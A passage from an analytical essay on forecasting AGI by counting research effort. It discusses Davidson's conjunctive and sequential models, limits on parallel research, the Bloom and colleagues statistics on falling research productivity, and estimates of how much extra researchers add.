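The project can finish in a given year only if exactly one step is left, so each figure is 10% multiplied by the chance that the first four steps are complete. That chance starts at zero and rises toward certainty, so the annual chance of finishing rises toward 10%. The same happens if the steps are measured in researcher-years or doublings of effort instead of years. No unit makes the chance of finishing constant, because it depends on how many steps are already complete.

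The need to do research in sequence is a reason to count years rather than researcher-years only if the steps have a minimum duration. If a step takes about ten years because researchers are searching for an idea that any of them might find, ten times as many researchers could find it in about a year and then start on the next step together. More people would not shorten a step that takes ten years because its experiment lasts that long.

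### Davidson's conjunctive and sequential models

Davidson tested how much such complications would change his forecast. In his conjunctive model, AGI requires several separate achievements, such as automating teaching and automating driving, which can come in any order. Each has its own first-trial probability and record of failure, and the probability of achieving them all is the product of their individual probabilities.

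With two achievements, he gives each a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of reaching a particular one within 64 years, by 2020, is 64/163, or 39%. The chance of reaching both is 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036. Given that AGI did not exist in 2020, the chance of getting it by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/84.6, or 5.4%. The figure is 4.2% with one achievement and 6.9% with 100.

Requiring more achievements raises the forecast slightly because Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first century of research at about 25%, however many achievements are required. He therefore gives a single achievement odds of 1/300, but gives two achievements odds of 1/100 each and ten achievements odds of 1/17 each. The extra requirements make success in the early decades very unlikely, which shifts probability to later decades, including the present one.

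His sequential model requires steps to be completed in a fixed order, with at most one per trial. He had to simulate this model, and found the same effects, but stronger. With ten steps, the annual chance of AGI starts below that of the single-step model and overtakes it after about 50 years. After that, the two chances differ by at most a factor of about two.

Both results depend on keeping the 25%. Davidson considers his odds of 1/300 low enough to allow for AGI needing many developments, but someone who disagrees should lower the 25% as well. He says one could reach a very low forecast by starting from odds of 1/1000 a year, assuming 100 separate requirements, and holding fixed the chance of success over 500 years instead of 100. These assumptions imply that a century of work had almost no chance of success. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident of that, but reasonable to give it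 some weight.

The results also depend on not knowing how many steps remain. After several decades, a forecaster who knows only that AGI does not yet exist must allow that a single step might be left. If the forecaster knows that several are left, the probability of AGI can fall sharply. Davidson gives an example that uses Laplace's 50% first-trial probability for each achievement and assumes 64 years of failure at all of them. AGI then has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 if one achievement remains, 4% if two remain, and 0.8% if three remain.

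Those figures would be the same if researchers had already managed 997 of 1,000 achievements, because the model assumes that success at one is no evidence of how hard the others are. Davidson acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. In reality, 997 successes would be good evidence that the last three are within reach.

The forecast changed little because Davidson excluded evidence about how far research has come, which a forecaster could use to estimate how many of the sequential steps remain. The small change is therefore not evidence that the number of these steps is unimportant. Davidson also ran both models in calendar years, so they cannot show whether years or researchers are the better unit.

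### Trammell's limit on useful effort

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, objects that standard growth models set no limit on how fast research can go. He argues that either research inputs or parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer, limits how much effort a field can use. Parallelization technology means the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. His examples include an accurate simulator of a production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

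A model can include a limit on how many researchers contribute at once by replacing the number of researchers, L, in the idea production function with the smaller of L and P, where P is the number who can work usefully with current methods. Suppose L starts at 100 and P at 1,000. If L grows by 20% a year and P by 5%, the field reaches the limit after about 17 years. After 30 years it has about 23,700 researchers, but only about 4,300 can work usefully.

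Trammell developed the model to study what happens once AI systems can do AI research, so that better algorithms add to the research workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and accelerate progress sharply. Trammell accepts that such data are informative. In his model, too, the feedback will not produce an explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If they have improved faster, he distinguishes three cases.

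If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, though less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth will not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues from the limited data so far that adding agents solves many problems faster, but that the gains shrink quickly on harder ones. Trammell expects that when AI systems replace human researchers, there will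 be a large one-time jump in how well researchers can work in parallel, because copies of an AI system are easier to coordinate than people. He also notes that automation could speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by giving each AI system better judgement about which experiments to run.

He thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually mattered more than the limit on using them. If so, counting effort may work for most of AI's history but mislead about its future. Once a field reaches the limit, extra researchers add researcher-years but no progress, and the number of useful trials depends on how quickly P rises.

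### Counting research cycles

When the need to work in sequence is the main limit on research, the natural unit of progress is a completed research cycle. In each cycle, researchers ask a question, run an experiment, interpret the result and choose the next question. Counting cycles gives the same forecast as counting years if the time per cycle, or turnaround time, stays fixed, because each year then contains the same number of cycles. If turnaround time changes, the number of cycles still tracks the work done, but the number of years no longer does.

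Suppose a field has completed one research cycle a year for 70 years without success, and the initial estimate of the chance of success per cycle was 1 in 300. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next ten cycles is 10/379, or 2.6%. If turnaround then falls to a month, even with no growth in the workforce, the next ten years contain 120 cycles and the chance of success is 120/489, or 25%.

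This comparison assumes that researchers learn as much from a one-month cycle as they did from a one-year cycle. If they got faster results by asking smaller questions, the extra cycles are worth less. Researchers may also learn more from a cycle when a thousand teams test different ideas than when ten do, in which case counting cycles leaves out some of the benefit of a larger field.

Serial limits also don't justify giving every cycle equal weight, because they are evidence about λ, not β. If β is above 0, the appropriate trial is a percentage increase in the total number of cycles. After 70 cycles, the next doubling takes another 70, or less than six years at one cycle a month.

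## Statistics on falling research productivity

The log-effort count requires β to be above 0, which means that a fixed number of researchers makes smaller percentage gains as a technology advances. The best-known evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared progress with research effort in the whole US economy, in computer chips, crops and medicine, and within individual companies. In nearly every case, effort had grown several times over while progress had kept the same pace or slowed.

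### How they measured effort and progress

Most of the figures below come from a 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues, who needed the number of researchers to calculate research productivity but usually had data only on spending. They therefore divided research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

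Adjusting only for consumer prices would have exaggerated the growth in effort, because skilled wages rise faster than prices as an economy gets richer. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, it employs no more people than before. Dividing spending by wages also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress differently in each case, using total factor productivity, transistors per chip or bushels per acre, for example. It defines an idea as something that raises the chosen measure by a constant percentage, and acknowledges that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

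### The US economy and Moore's law

US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 21st century, or 4.3% a year. Davidson uses the same rate for an ordinary field. Growth in total factor productivity fell by less than half over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. If it had stayed constant, an economy growing at 2% a year in the 1930s would now be growing at 46%.

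Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers worldwide. Effort was more than 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971, but the doublings came no faster, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of each company's research they count. The published paper also measures progress by total factor productivity in chipmaking. By that measure, research productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 13, according to Bui's (2025) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*.

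### Crops, medicine and companies

Crops make a good test because, as Clancy points out, an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on improving corn and soybean seeds grew 23-fold. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort grew much less, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year instead of falling.

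In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. For each disease, they multiplied its share of deaths, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in mortality from it. They measured effort by the number of publications about the disease. Cancer research saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of 4.8 when they counted trials, but only 1.2 when they counted all publications. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, since researchers can divide the same work among more papers.

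The number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort also fell, by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007. By 2014, it had recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level.

To check that these cases were not unusual, they also studied publicly traded US companies. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at only about 12% of these firms. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because sales growth depends on much besides research and companies tend to grow more slowly as they get larger. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, although including them hardly changes the result. The published paper adds census data on manufacturers. Bui reports that manufacturers' research productivity fell by 6% a year even when the authors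 counted scientists directly, so the decline does not depend on dividing by wages.

### The implied values of β

To get β from these figures, Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. Research productivity is then δ × A^(−β), so if A grows by g percent a year, research productivity falls by about β × g percent. Therefore

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth in technology

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is growth of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. In the US economy, total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, so β is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4.

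| Measure of progress | Growth in effort | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybean yield, seed research only | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
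| Soybean yield, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat yield, seed research only | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat yield, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Company sales | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Company stock-market value | 3.1-fold | −9.2% | 0.9 |
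| Company employment | 4.0-fold | −14.5% | 1.8 |
| Company sales per employee | 1.6-fold | −4.5% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β. Both are true because effort in chips grew so quickly and produced so much progress. With β at 0.2, each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies the number of transistors per chip by 2^(1/0.2), or 32. With β at 3.4, it raises total factor productivity by only 23%. The log-effort count is equally valid for either, because it only requires β to be above 0.

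β also depends on the scale used to measure progress, since squaring the measure doubles its growth rate and halves β. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that the equation can fit any record of effort and growth if β can differ between sectors and periods. The table therefore describes the decline without testing what caused it.

The assumption that λ is 1 is a more serious problem for choosing a count. Bloom and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that a lower value would shrink the decline without removing it. They tried λ = 3/4, and note that even halving the growth in effort would leave research productivity falling. But steady progress in chips would fit λ = 0 and β = 0 equally well. The statistics are therefore strong evidence against the usual case for counting raw effort, but, like any record of steady growth, they can't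 show whether the log-effort count or the calendar count should replace it.

### Falling productivity is not falling progress

Percentage growth per researcher can fall while absolute progress rises. Doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million between 1971 and 2014. The number added each year grew by the same factor, while research effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 100,000-fold.

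In the wider economy, absolute productivity gains rose in total but fell per researcher. At 1.5% a year, total factor productivity roughly tripled from the 1930s to the early 21st century. Its growth rate fell by less than half, so the yearly absolute gain was larger at the end than at the start. But the number of researchers grew 23-fold, far more than the yearly gain did.

Falling research productivity does not imply stagnation either. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay for the Roots of Progress website, makes this point against popular readings of the paper. Technology can keep growing at a steady rate as long as effort does too. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. If effort stopped growing, percentage growth would decline gradually toward zero,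 but technology would continue to improve.

### Total factor productivity as a measure of ideas

Economists calculate total factor productivity growth as the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital can't explain. It therefore includes the effects of better management, changes in regulation and workers moving between companies, as well as new technology. If it misses many ideas, research may be more productive than it seems.

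Measurement error would have to take an unusual form to explain the decline. According to Bui's summary of the published paper's reply, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of the data, so the true growth rate would have to double just as often for research productivity to be constant. Underestimating growth by a constant percentage point a year would make almost no difference. Transistor counts and crop yields are also physical quantities that don't depend on how economists calculate output.

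This reply doesn't establish that advanced technology is the cause. Companies may have shifted toward defensive research, which protects their market position without improving their products, or regulation may have slowed the same work. In either case, δ in the idea production function would fall over time, and β could be 0. A researcher-year in 2026 would still produce less progress than one in 1956, but because of these changes rather than the progress made in between. This matters for AI because a new field might avoid the defensive research and regulation of an old industry, but a β above 0 would still lower its research productivity as its technology advanced.

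### Spreading effort over more products

In second-wave growth models, a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Suppose 100 researchers are improving 10 products, and later 1,000 researchers are improving 100. Each product has ten researchers in both periods, so it improves at the same rate. Statistics for the whole economy would show ten times the research effort but no faster growth, even though improving a product had not become harder.

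Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies to test this explanation. Chips are a single line of products, and effort on them rose 18-fold without making them improve any faster. But in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell argues that the case studies didn't settle the matter. He cites a reply by Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2025), who argue that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall in every long-lived product but stay constant in the economy as a whole. Case studies of established technologies would miss the new products where research is still easy.

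Trammell has found a different problem with second-wave models. Nearly all of them imply that an economy could produce unlimited output in almost no time by rapidly cutting the number of products and moving all its researchers to the remaining ones. Any country or large company could have tried something similar, and he finds it implausible that they have all missed such a large opportunity.

The exception is the first of these models, which Alwyn Young published in 1998. Extra researchers working on the same product add very little in this model, because the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 researchers to 10,000 would speed up progress by about 45%. The model avoids the absurd result and fits Moore's law without assuming any increase in difficulty. Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the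 fall in research productivity.

### Whether progress should be a percentage

According to an essay for the OECD on the replies to Bloom and colleagues, there is considerable consensus among economists that steady percentage gains have tended to require more and more research effort. They disagree mainly about whether percentage gains are the right measure. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short early comment on the working paper, asked why percentage gains should be the benchmark.

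The economist Thomas Philippon has proposed an alternative, additive growth, in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If he is right, a falling percentage growth rate needs no special explanation.

Researcher productivity still falls if growth is additive. If the yearly gain stays constant while the number of researchers rises 23-fold, the absolute gain per researcher falls 23-fold. In the idea production function, constant yearly gains alongside exponentially growing effort are possible over the long run only if λ is 0 and β is 1. Additive growth therefore implies that extra researchers are less valuable than they would be under steady percentage growth.

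### Patents and growth since the 1970s

Fort and colleagues ask how many ideas, counted by patents, a given amount of research produces, and separately how much growth those ideas bring. Their data cover US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021, whereas many earlier studies used only publicly listed companies or only manufacturers.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. They fell among listed companies, which helps explain why earlier researchers found a decline. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and more than 4.5% more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth not explained by patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas have not become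 harder to find, but growth has.

Some of their results are less favourable. After they control for changes in each firm's research spending, the average number of patents granted declines over time. Only two of 18 such tests show a decline, but this one uses the most direct measures of both ideas and effort. They also acknowledge that many ideas never become patents, and that these may be the ones that have become harder to find.

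Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion for US manufacturing. They find that an extra dollar of research had a growing effect on productivity between 1976 and 2018. Yet Jones reports that growth in manufacturing productivity fell from 1.6% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.4% in 2003–2021. Both can be true if something other than research was holding manufacturing back. In that case, dividing all growth by all research effort, as Bloom and colleagues do, would wrongly count the resulting losses as a fall in research productivity.

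The patent data still don't show that β is 0. In the idea production function with λ = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is δ × A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. If β were 0 and the stock of ideas tripled, ideas per researcher would also triple. A 1.5-fold rise would instead imply a β of about 0.63. Patents per research dollar can therefore rise while percentage growth per researcher falls. Fort and colleagues have good evidence against the β of 3.4 for the whole economy, but a β of 0.63 is enough to support the log-effort count.

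### Which count each reading supports

Obstacles to having ideas matter more for forecasting AGI than obstacles to turning ideas into economic growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* asks whether adding many AI researchers would raise growth if a shortage of ideas is not what limits it. Even if they did little for growth, they could still produce the ideas that AGI requires. The table gives the count that follows from each reading of the statistics.

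| Reading of the statistics | If each 1% gain is equally likely to bring AGI | If each equal absolute gain is equally likely to bring AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced technology is harder to improve (λ = 1, β above 0) | Log-effort count | Raw-effort count only if β is 1 |
| Extra researchers barely speed up a product, and difficulty does not rise (λ near 0, β = 0) | Calendar count | Years, with later years counting for more |
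| Growth is additive (λ = 0, β = 1) | Logarithm of elapsed time | Calendar count |
| Ideas per researcher stay roughly constant (λ = 1, β near 1) | Log-effort count | Raw-effort count |

The patent evidence makes the best case for counting researcher-years, but patents vary too much in importance for the case to be convincing. A β near 1 seemed an unlikely coincidence in the abstract, yet patents per research dollar have changed far less than research spending has. Someone who thinks that AGI requires one more good idea, and that every patent-sized idea is equally likely to be it, could reasonably count raw effort. However, breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell sharply.

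Second-wave models can also support the raw-effort count if many separate lines of research could each lead to AGI. A field with ten times as many researchers would pursue ten times as many lines, each improving at the usual rate, and would have ten times the chance of success each year. If only one line can lead to AGI and extra researchers barely speed it up, the calendar count is right.

Under the usual assumption about percentage gains, the statistics favour the log-effort count as long as extra researchers contribute substantially. They are less reliable for young fields. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose considerably from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, and they suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find at first. While ideas are getting easier to find, each doubling of effort brings a larger percentage gain than the last, so a forecaster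 who counts all doublings equally will give too little weight to recent ones.

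## Estimates of what extra researchers working in parallel add

The case for the log-effort count depends on λ being well above 0, which Bloom and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Economists have tried to estimate λ separately, but research effort and technology have usually grown together, so it is hard to tell what each contributes.

### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

In the idea production function, the percentage growth of technology is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If that growth is steady, the rise in L^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so

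λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

Rearranging gives

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of effort

This ratio is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Both growth rates are easy to observe, but they don't determine λ and β separately, which economists call an identification problem.

Erdil and colleagues report that US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, so λ/β is about 0.27. These figures fit λ = 1 with β = 3.65, where researchers don't get in each other's way but progress becomes much harder. They fit λ = 0.1 with β = 0.37 equally well, where extra researchers add very little and progress becomes only slightly harder. Setting both to 0 also fits.

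Published values of λ and β can therefore differ while describing the same history. Bloom and colleagues' published paper puts β at about 3.1 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. The ratio λ/β is 0.32 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

Growth is never perfectly steady, so in principle its irregularities could be used to separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues tried this with 66 years of US data. But effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, so the data held only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and they could not rule out λ = 0. The ratio was much more certain, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is above 0. They conclude that these data alone don't justify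 believing that a growing research workforce raised US productivity.

### Why λ matters in a surge

Suppose one project employs 100 people for a year and another employs one person for 100 years. Both use 100 researcher-years. In the idea production function, progress depends on the sum of L^λ over the years, which is the same for both projects only if λ is 1.

| λ | 100 people for one year | One person for 100 years |
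|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |

If λ is 0.5, the large team achieves only as much in one year as one person would in ten years. If λ is 0, it achieves no more than one person would in the same year.

This difference doesn't show up in a steadily growing field. A forecaster who assumes too low a λ will also infer too low a β, and the two errors cancel as long as effort keeps growing at the same rate.

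They stop cancelling when effort jumps. Suppose the US research workforce suddenly grows tenfold and then resumes its usual growth of 5.15% a year. Each row of the table below fits the steady history equally well. The second column shows how many ordinary years' worth of trials the field completes in the first year after the jump, counting each 1% increase in the running total of L^λ as a trial. The other columns show how much higher technology is than without the jump.

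| λ and β | Trials in first year, in ordinary years | Technology after 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3.65 | 8 | +52% | +84% | +88% |
| 0.5 and 1.83 | 3 | +24% | +68% | +88% |
| 0.1 and 0.37 | 1.3 | +4% | +17% | +88% |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as λ is above 0, the eventual gain depends only on the ratio, but λ determines how long that gain takes to arrive, which could be decades or centuries. A forecast of AGI within the next ten or twenty years, after a period of very rapid hiring, therefore needs an estimate of λ as well as the ratio.

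### Patent equations and research teams

In the 1980s and 1990s, economists estimated the elasticity of patents with respect to research effort, often by comparing companies. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson collected the results in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). Pakes and Griliches (1984) estimated an elasticity of 0.56. Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1988) found 0.16 to 0.34, and Kortum found 0.12 to 0.3 in the early 1990s. Doubling research effort brings 9% more patents at an elasticity of 0.12 and 47% more at 0.56. Estimates from Fort and colleagues' newer data on US firms fall in the same range.

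Estimates from studies of whole countries vary more. Those in the same collection range from 0.10 to 0.85 for λ and from −0.44 to 0.98 for β. A negative β means that progress gets easier as technology advances.

The company estimates are the best evidence that λ is well below 1, but they measure what happens when one company expands, not when a whole field does. If rival companies are racing for the same inventions, a company that doubles its research will win some patents that a rival would otherwise have won, so the field gains less than the estimate suggests. But a field can also double by adding companies that work on different problems. Patents could then double too, even if each company would get little from doubling its own staff. Changes in patent law can also alter the number of patents without any change in research.

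Besiroglu and colleagues made their own estimate for AI research, using 136 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They measured how far each model improved on the standard models of its time, and compared this with the computing power used to train it and the quality of the team behind it. To measure team quality, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records.

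Across the two tasks they studied, a 1% increase in a team's measured human capital was associated with about 0.25% to 0.35% faster progress for the same computing power. At the midpoint of 0.3%, doubling human capital makes progress 23% faster. But they acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit, so a doubling on their scale may not correspond to twice as many people. Like the patent equations, the estimate concerns the size or quality of one team. Ten teams trying different ideas might add much more than one team ten times as large.

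### Chess engines and other software

The clearest separate estimates of λ and β come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues measured progress using the engine's rating at 255 dates from 2013 onward, converting each gain into the increase in computing speed that would have produced it. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

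The number of tests did not rise in step with the engine's efficiency, so the two effects were easier to separate. The best estimates were 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β, which gives a ratio of 0.825. At that value of λ, doubling the number of tests per day speeds up progress by about 31%. The estimate of λ was significantly different from zero (p = 0.004).

Dividing efficiency's growth rate (55% a year) by that of tests (23%) would have given a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. This shortcut assumes that technology has settled into steady growth, which takes a long time when λ is low.

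Stockfish is weaker evidence about people, because each test is a batch of computer games rather than a researcher's work, and more tests need not mean more programmers. Volunteers may also supply more computing power when the project has promising ideas to test, so some of the apparent effect of testing may come from the ideas themselves. Erdil and colleagues did not find a way to correct for this.

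For each of four other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Their median estimates of the ratio were 1.08 for linear programming, 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.54 for programs that solve logical constraints.

The same calculations gave median values of λ between 1.3 and 2.1. Values above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, but the 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0. One growth rate is not enough to separate λ from β, and the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions, under which λ had a median of 1 and could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.08 to 12.7.

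### The ratio for recent AI research

Forethought's 2025 study of automated AI research estimates the ratio because it determines whether progress would speed up once AI systems did all the research. With a fixed amount of hardware, progress would speed up if the ratio were above 1.

The study starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. As a rough check, it divides the yearly efficiency gain of the median computer science algorithm, 28%, by the yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7%, which gives a ratio of 4. It also allows for improvements that measures of training efficiency miss. Techniques applied after training might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might do the same. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. The study then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing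 power for experiments and might have made slower progress without it. The growth rates come from data, but the adjustments are judgements, and they determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a median of 1.2, and say that guesswork strongly influences their results. Their ratio also reflects how much research progress depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments. Even when the ratio is known, λ affects how fast progress accelerates in their model. If the ratio stays at 1.2 and progress depends only on thinking, then after ten doublings of software the next one takes about a third as long as the first did if λ is 1, but three quarters as long if λ is 0.25.

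In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler estimate for the leading AI companies. They took algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. They measured growth in effort by the growth of research staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Companies don't publish how they divide their spending, so Cunningham and colleagues assumed that effort also triples each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

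Other estimates of algorithmic progress that they list would change the ratio considerably. If effort triples each year, a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives a ratio of 0.8 and a tenfold gain gives 2.1. Whose effort is counted matters even more. Staff at a few young companies can triple in a year because they start small, while the wider field grows much more slowly. If effort grew at the 11% a year that Davidson uses for AI research as a whole, a yearly tripling of efficiency would imply a ratio above 10.

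The formula may also no longer apply, because research effort has stopped growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They left this increase out of their calculation, partly because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

A surge like this could help measure λ if companies published how much effort they used and how fast their algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI systems instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computing power.

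### Which values come from data

| Estimate | λ | λ/β | What comes from data | What is a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent equations, 1984–1993 | 0.12–0.56 | none | Response of patents to research effort | Treating patents as ideas |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, computer vision | 0.25–0.35 | none | Progress by teams of differing quality | The scale for human capital |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | 1.33 ± 0.82 | 0.25 | The ratio, but hardly λ | Requiring λ to be above 0 for the ratio |
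| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.825 | Both | Counting tests as effort |
| Erdil and colleagues, four other kinds of software | 1.3–2.1, very uncertain | 1.1–3.5 | One growth rate for each | Starting beliefs about λ and β |
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | 1 | 0.32 | The ratio | λ |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 0.31 | None of its own | λ and β |
| Forethought | none | 0.5–2 | Growth rates | Adjustments for capabilities and hardware |
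| Davidson and Houlden | none | 0.4–3.6 | Growth rates | Adjustments and the width of the range |
| Cunningham and colleagues | none | 1 | Growth in efficiency, staff and chips | Growth in total effort |

The more precise estimates of λ lie between about 0.1 and 0.6, but they are for companies, teams and chess tests. Nobody has a precise estimate for a whole field, where λ could be higher if newcomers work on different problems. Still, these estimates are evidence against both λ = 0, which the calendar count assumes, and λ = 1, which both counts of researcher-years assume.

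A forecaster who uses an exponent of 0.4 can still count log effort, but should add up L^0.4 instead of L. A year with 1,000 researchers then counts as 16 years of one person's work, and tripling the staff makes progress 55% faster at first rather than three times as fast. This hardly changes the forecast for decades of steady growth, but it greatly reduces the number of trials in the recent surge.

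## Unequal output among researchers and how to weight their years

Adding up researcher-years counts every researcher's year equally. But a small minority of researchers produce much of the published work, and a field that grows quickly may take on people who contribute less than its founders did. In that case, headcount overstates how fast research effort has grown, and a forecaster who counts trials in researcher-years will count too many recent ones.

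### How concentrated output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka studied 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* who had published between 1907 and 1916. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, he found that the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and about one had ten.

The table applies this rule to an imaginary field with 1,000 single-paper authors. It stops at 31 papers, where the rule predicts about one author.

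| Papers per author | Authors | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 62% | 25% |
| 2–4 | 424 | 26% | 27% |
| 5–9 | 116 | 7% | 19% |
| 10–31 | 73 | 5% | 30% |

This distribution has a heavy tail, so people far above the average are common enough to account for a large share of the total. Sprint times have no such tail. In the 2016 Olympic men's 100-metre final, the winner finished in 9.81 seconds and the runner-up in 9.89.

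Output is even more concentrated in newer data. *Productivity of a Scientist* describes a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published every year, but their names were on 41.7% of all papers and on 87.1% of papers with over 1,000 citations. AI research may be similar. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, ten of 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup.

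### Ability, luck and eight hurdles

In 1957, William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, analysed publication records from several large laboratories. He found that output followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of a person's output follows a bell curve.

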